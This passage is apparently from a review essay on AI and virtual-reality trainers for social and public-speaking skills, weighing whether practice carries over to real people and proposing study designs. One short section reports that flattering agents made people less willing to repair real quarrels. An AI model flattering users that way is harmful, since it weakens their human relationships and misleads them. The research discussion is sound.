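| Less help over time | Present in Jibo, whose transfer is uncertain |
| A planned end | Recommended here from reasoning, without a direct test |

### What the user practises

A narrow target lets users practise one skill many times and helps them notice when to use it. Someone who has answered 200 remarks about good and bad days knows what to listen for. But the Dutch pupils also had a narrow target, so having one isn't enough by itself. A narrow target also limits what can transfer, since practice in showing sympathy doesn't teach anyone how to change the subject.

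Stokes and Baer recommended varied examples because they should stop a skill from becoming tied to one partner or place. In Amsterdam, the patients who practised in real life had more variety and improved more, but they also met real people, which could explain the difference.

Noora would be a good program for testing the effect of variety. Half the users could get 200 different remarks and the other half 20 remarks ten times each. Everyone would then talk to a person who made remarks that neither group had seen.

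### How the agent responds

Of the agent behaviours that might support transfer, specific feedback has the best experimental support. It can identify what the user should change, while a partner's frown shows only that something went wrong. With MACH, students who saw measurements of their behaviour did better with a human interviewer than students who practised without them.

*Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who practised with feedback from IMBUE, a communication trainer for adults, improved their skills more than people who used the same simulation without feedback. The skill gains also carried over to new situations.

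Specific feedback may reduce anxiety too. In *Designing and evaluating LLM-driven coaching agents for VR public speaking practice* (Chang, Che and Zhang, 2026), 120 people gave speeches to virtual judges. Half received comments on their own speech, and half received generic feedback designed to take up as much attention. Those who received specific comments reported a larger fall in anxiety. Their anxiety was still lower a month later, but it was measured in the same virtual room. The researchers did not test anyone in front of a real audience and say their results don't show real-world transfer.

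It is less clear how personal the feedback must be. In the large empathy trial, 92 seconds of generic video produced more than half as much gain as a personal AI coach.

Rising difficulty should let users succeed early and still prepare them for awkward partners, but the trials of the interview trainer did not compare this with a version in which the manager stayed friendly.

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual reality exposure therapy with graded interviewer reactions for public speaking anxiety*, plan a trial with 92 Korean students. One group will meet an interviewer who is friendly in the first session, neutral in the second and displeased in the third, when he sighs and whispers to a colleague. The other group will hear automated questions with no reactions. If the first group improves more, the cause could be the rising difficulty or the presence of an interviewer who reacts.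 A third group that met the same interviewer in a random order would help separate these explanations. The planned outcomes don't include an interview with a real person.

A partner who can be bored or displeased makes practice more realistic, and an anxious user may learn that displeasure is bearable. But the best experiment on this point found a disadvantage. In *Public speaking training in front of a supportive audience in Virtual Reality*, Kroczek and Mühlberger (2023) had 73 people practise a presentation in front of a supportive virtual audience, an unsupportive one or an empty room. The participants then gave the presentation in a real university course over Zoom, where they were rated by instructors who didn't know how they had practised.

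Speakers who had practised with the supportive audience seemed 0.84 standard deviations more confident than those who had practised with the unsupportive one (p = 0.018). The two groups did not differ significantly in speaking quality. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had practised in an empty room, so the experiment doesn't show whether the supportive audience made speakers seem more confident or the unsupportive one made them seem less confident.

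Other experiments measured effects during the speech itself. In *Examining speakers’ subjective and bio-behavioral responses to audience-induced social-evaluative threat*, speakers felt more anxious in front of an unsupportive virtual audience. In *How gender shapes public speaking in virtual reality*, a positive audience made speakers less anxious and more satisfied with their performance, but an expert's ratings showed no such effect.

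These results are a reason to start with a supportive partner, but they do not show that the partner should always stay supportive, because Kroczek and Mühlberger's participants had only one practice session. The researchers had also decided in advance how the audience would react, so its boredom, unlike the customer's anger in Rehearsal, gave speakers no information about what to change.

Therapists already use difficult audiences in a planned way. *Treating social anxiety disorder remotely with cognitive therapy* describes nine filmed audiences for practising presentations. In the more challenging ones, some people look distracted or check their watches. The patient can face a standard audience first and compare what they feared with what happened.

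### Handing over to people

Reducing help over time should prepare users for conversations in which nobody prompts them. Jibo's hints became rarer, but the study did not compare this with a version that kept them. Noora prompted its users every time and they still improved with a person, so reducing help may not be necessary for near transfer.

Elbaum and colleagues cite a study in which students who practised mathematics with an AI assistant that supplied finished solutions later scored lower than students who had never used an assistant. An assistant that gave hints did not have this effect. Conversation may be different, but a trainer that always supplies the next sentence could cause the same problem. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same robot, removing the hints for only one group and then having everyone talk to a stranger.

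Tasks with real people, like the weekly homework in PEERS, put practice where the skill is needed and where other people can reward it.

The human-led trial in *Social skills group training in children with autism spectrum disorder* comes close to testing this choice. It randomly assigned groups of autistic children to training (47 children), training with parent and teacher involvement (51) or usual care (24). All the trained children had homework. In the second condition, parents also attended eight sessions on supporting their child, and teachers spoke with the therapist by phone about opportunities for practice.

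Parents reported better everyday social functioning for children in both training groups than for those in usual care, by 0.39 standard deviations with training alone and 0.43 with extra parent and teacher involvement. The difference between the two training groups was not significant. Teachers saw significant gains only in the group with extra involvement. Self-control (0.59) and cooperation (0.34) improved more in that group than with training alone.

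The teachers' result could mean that support at school helped the skills transfer to school, or that the teachers looked harder for improvement after helping to produce it. An observer who did not know which group each child was in could have settled this. The trial also doesn't show whether the homework helped, because both training groups had it.

Researchers could easily use an agent to make the missing comparison. All participants would do the same daily practice with the agent, and half would also get one small task to try with another person, such as answering a colleague's remark with a question. Researchers should record how many people attempt the task, since it may put off the most anxious participants.

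A planned end gives the user a date by which to rely on people instead of the agent. Noora's trial lasted four weeks, but the researchers chose that length for the study and did not compare it with open-ended use. A fixed date could also come too early for users who improve slowly. The course might work better if it ended after the user had managed a few conversations without rehearsing, and if the user could return for a new goal.

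### Choices that favour substitution

Features that encourage users to replace human contact with an agent are often pleasant, so they are easy to mistake for good teaching. After the forgotten birthday dinner, a training agent might play the hurt friend, let the user practise an apology and suggest phoning the real friend that evening. A companion agent's reassurance may well feel better, but it doesn't lead the user to contact the friend.

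Flattery is the best-tested of the agent behaviours that can harm human relationships. It made people less willing to repair real quarrels. The evidence on heavy use is weaker.

Advice on demand may help an employee ask a manager a good question, or the employee may rely on the advice and not ask the manager at all. ChatGPT may have replaced conversations in this way for the people who reported more contact with others after giving it up.

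### One week from agent to person

Suppose a woman in a new job wants to talk more with her colleagues at lunch and has chosen to practise follow-up questions. A week might go like this:

| Day | With the agent | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Answers ten remarks from different characters by text, with feedback on each | No task |
| Tuesday | Answers ten new remarks aloud, with feedback at the end | Notices one moment at lunch when a question would fit |
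| Wednesday | Has one short conversation without hints | Writes down what might go wrong, then asks a friendly colleague one question |
| Thursday | Talks to a distracted character and practises ending the conversation | Asks someone she knows less well |
| Friday | Spends two minutes comparing her predictions with what happened | Goes to lunch without rehearsing |
| Weekend | No practice | Meets or phones someone she likes |

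The agent does less as the week goes on, and she practises with the difficult partner only after some success. If the colleague on Wednesday gives a short answer, the agent can ask what she had expected and what else might explain it. It should not decide whether the colleague was annoyed, because it has only her account.

Some people should change the plan. A socially anxious woman who already asks good questions could skip Monday and Tuesday, because more rehearsal might become a safety behaviour for her. Someone who finds the canteen too noisy could talk to one colleague at the coffee machine instead.

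This is an untested illustration, and a week may be too short for many people. A month-long version could be run as an experiment in which one group does everything and another does only the part with the agent.

### Whether the newest trainers test transfer

Language models make it easy to build a partner for almost any conversation. SocialWise (Tang, 2025) runs in a web browser. Autistic users choose a situation such as ordering food, or write their own, and then type or speak to a GPT-4o-mini character. When they press a button, the program gives feedback on their tone and engagement and suggests alternative wording, drawing partly on a collection of therapy documents.

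In Tang's pilot, 34 autistic adults rated the tool 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness, and all said they would recommend it. Half said one benefit was less anxiety in real conversations. But participants had to complete only one role-play before answering, and nobody observed them in a real conversation, so some may have been reporting what they hoped would happen. Tang leaves formal clinical testing to future work.

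Elbaum and colleagues built the program Lilo for children who argue in group chats. The child joins two AI characters, Sagi and Reut, in a chat that looks like WhatsApp. Sagi refuses to invite Reut to his birthday party because it is for boys only. A mentor, also called Lilo, uses red, yellow and green lights to tell the child to stop, think about the other side or carry on.

Unlike the interview trainer, Lilo gets easier as the conversation goes on. Its characters start at their most stubborn and soften after two or three constructive messages, as people in a real argument might. At the hardest level, 18% of the mentor's lights were green, compared with 88% at the easiest. Children reached the easier levels by writing good messages and then faced more agreeable characters, so this difference isn't evidence of learning.

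In the study, 28 children aged 9 to 11, whom the researchers describe as neurotypical, each took part in one session. Among the 26 with complete surveys, confidence in coping with unpleasant messages rose from 4.85 to 5.77 out of 7 (p = 0.001), but the strategies they said they would use hardly changed. The study had no control group, and an experimenter asked the confidence questions aloud, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

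Confidence is also a doubtful measure of transfer. In the IMBUE trial, people's skills carried over to new situations, but their gains in confidence did not. Elbaum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how children communicate afterwards and propose a longer classroom study of real group chats. A simpler first step would be to have each child chat with two unfamiliar people before and after training, and have someone score the chats without knowing which came first.

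So neither program has been shown to change how its users talk to other people. The studies of Noora and Rehearsal both tested users with a human partner, so such tests are feasible even for a new language-model trainer.

Reviews also find little evidence. *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism* (Sohn, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found only ten studies up to February 2025 that met its criteria, including some on diagnosis. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* (Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis, 2026) found 24 randomised trials across autism, dyslexia and other conditions. It calls for larger and longer trials to establish whether early gains become lasting improvements in functioning.

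### A stronger design in Denmark

The Danish STEPS trial will follow autistic adults for longer and measure many more aspects of their lives. *The Effect of Virtual Reality–Based Social Cognitive Training for Autistic Adults* (Andresen, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan to recruit 140 people and randomly assign them to usual care, either alone or with 12 weekly sessions of virtual reality training. The researchers had enrolled 97 people by December 2025 and expected results in December 2026.

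In the training, a therapist plays characters in places such as a bus, a café or an office. Participants practise situations they have chosen, including small talk, misunderstandings and setting boundaries. They can then watch a replay from the other person's point of view. If the participant agrees, a relative joins one session near the start to describe everyday difficulties and one at the end to help with transfer.

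The researchers will test participants after three months, when the training ends, and again three months later. Trained assessors who don't know which group each participant is in will score social performance. People who know the participants will report on their everyday social behaviour. The participants will answer questions about wellbeing, social anxiety and unwanted effects of treatment. They will also complete the masking questionnaire, so the researchers can check whether better social scores come with more masking.

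The main outcome is weaker than the rest of the design because participants rate themselves on the Social Responsiveness Scale and will know whether they had the training. Andresen and colleagues considered using a sham version of virtual reality to control for expectations but lacked the resources. They hope that reports from other people will help, but a relative who attended the sessions may have expectations too. The blind assessors' scores will therefore be especially important.

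That scale also conflicts somewhat with the trial's aims. The researchers want to support participants' own goals without enforcing non-autistic norms, but the scale counts autistic social traits as impairment.

The trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.40, as observers reported for human-led training with young people, the chance would be about 60%, or somewhat higher after adjusting for starting scores. A statistically non-significant result would therefore not rule out a useful benefit.

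STEPS also compares a whole course of treatment with usual care. A good result would support the combination of therapist, virtual practice and relatives, but it would not show that any one of them was necessary or that a language model could replace the therapist.
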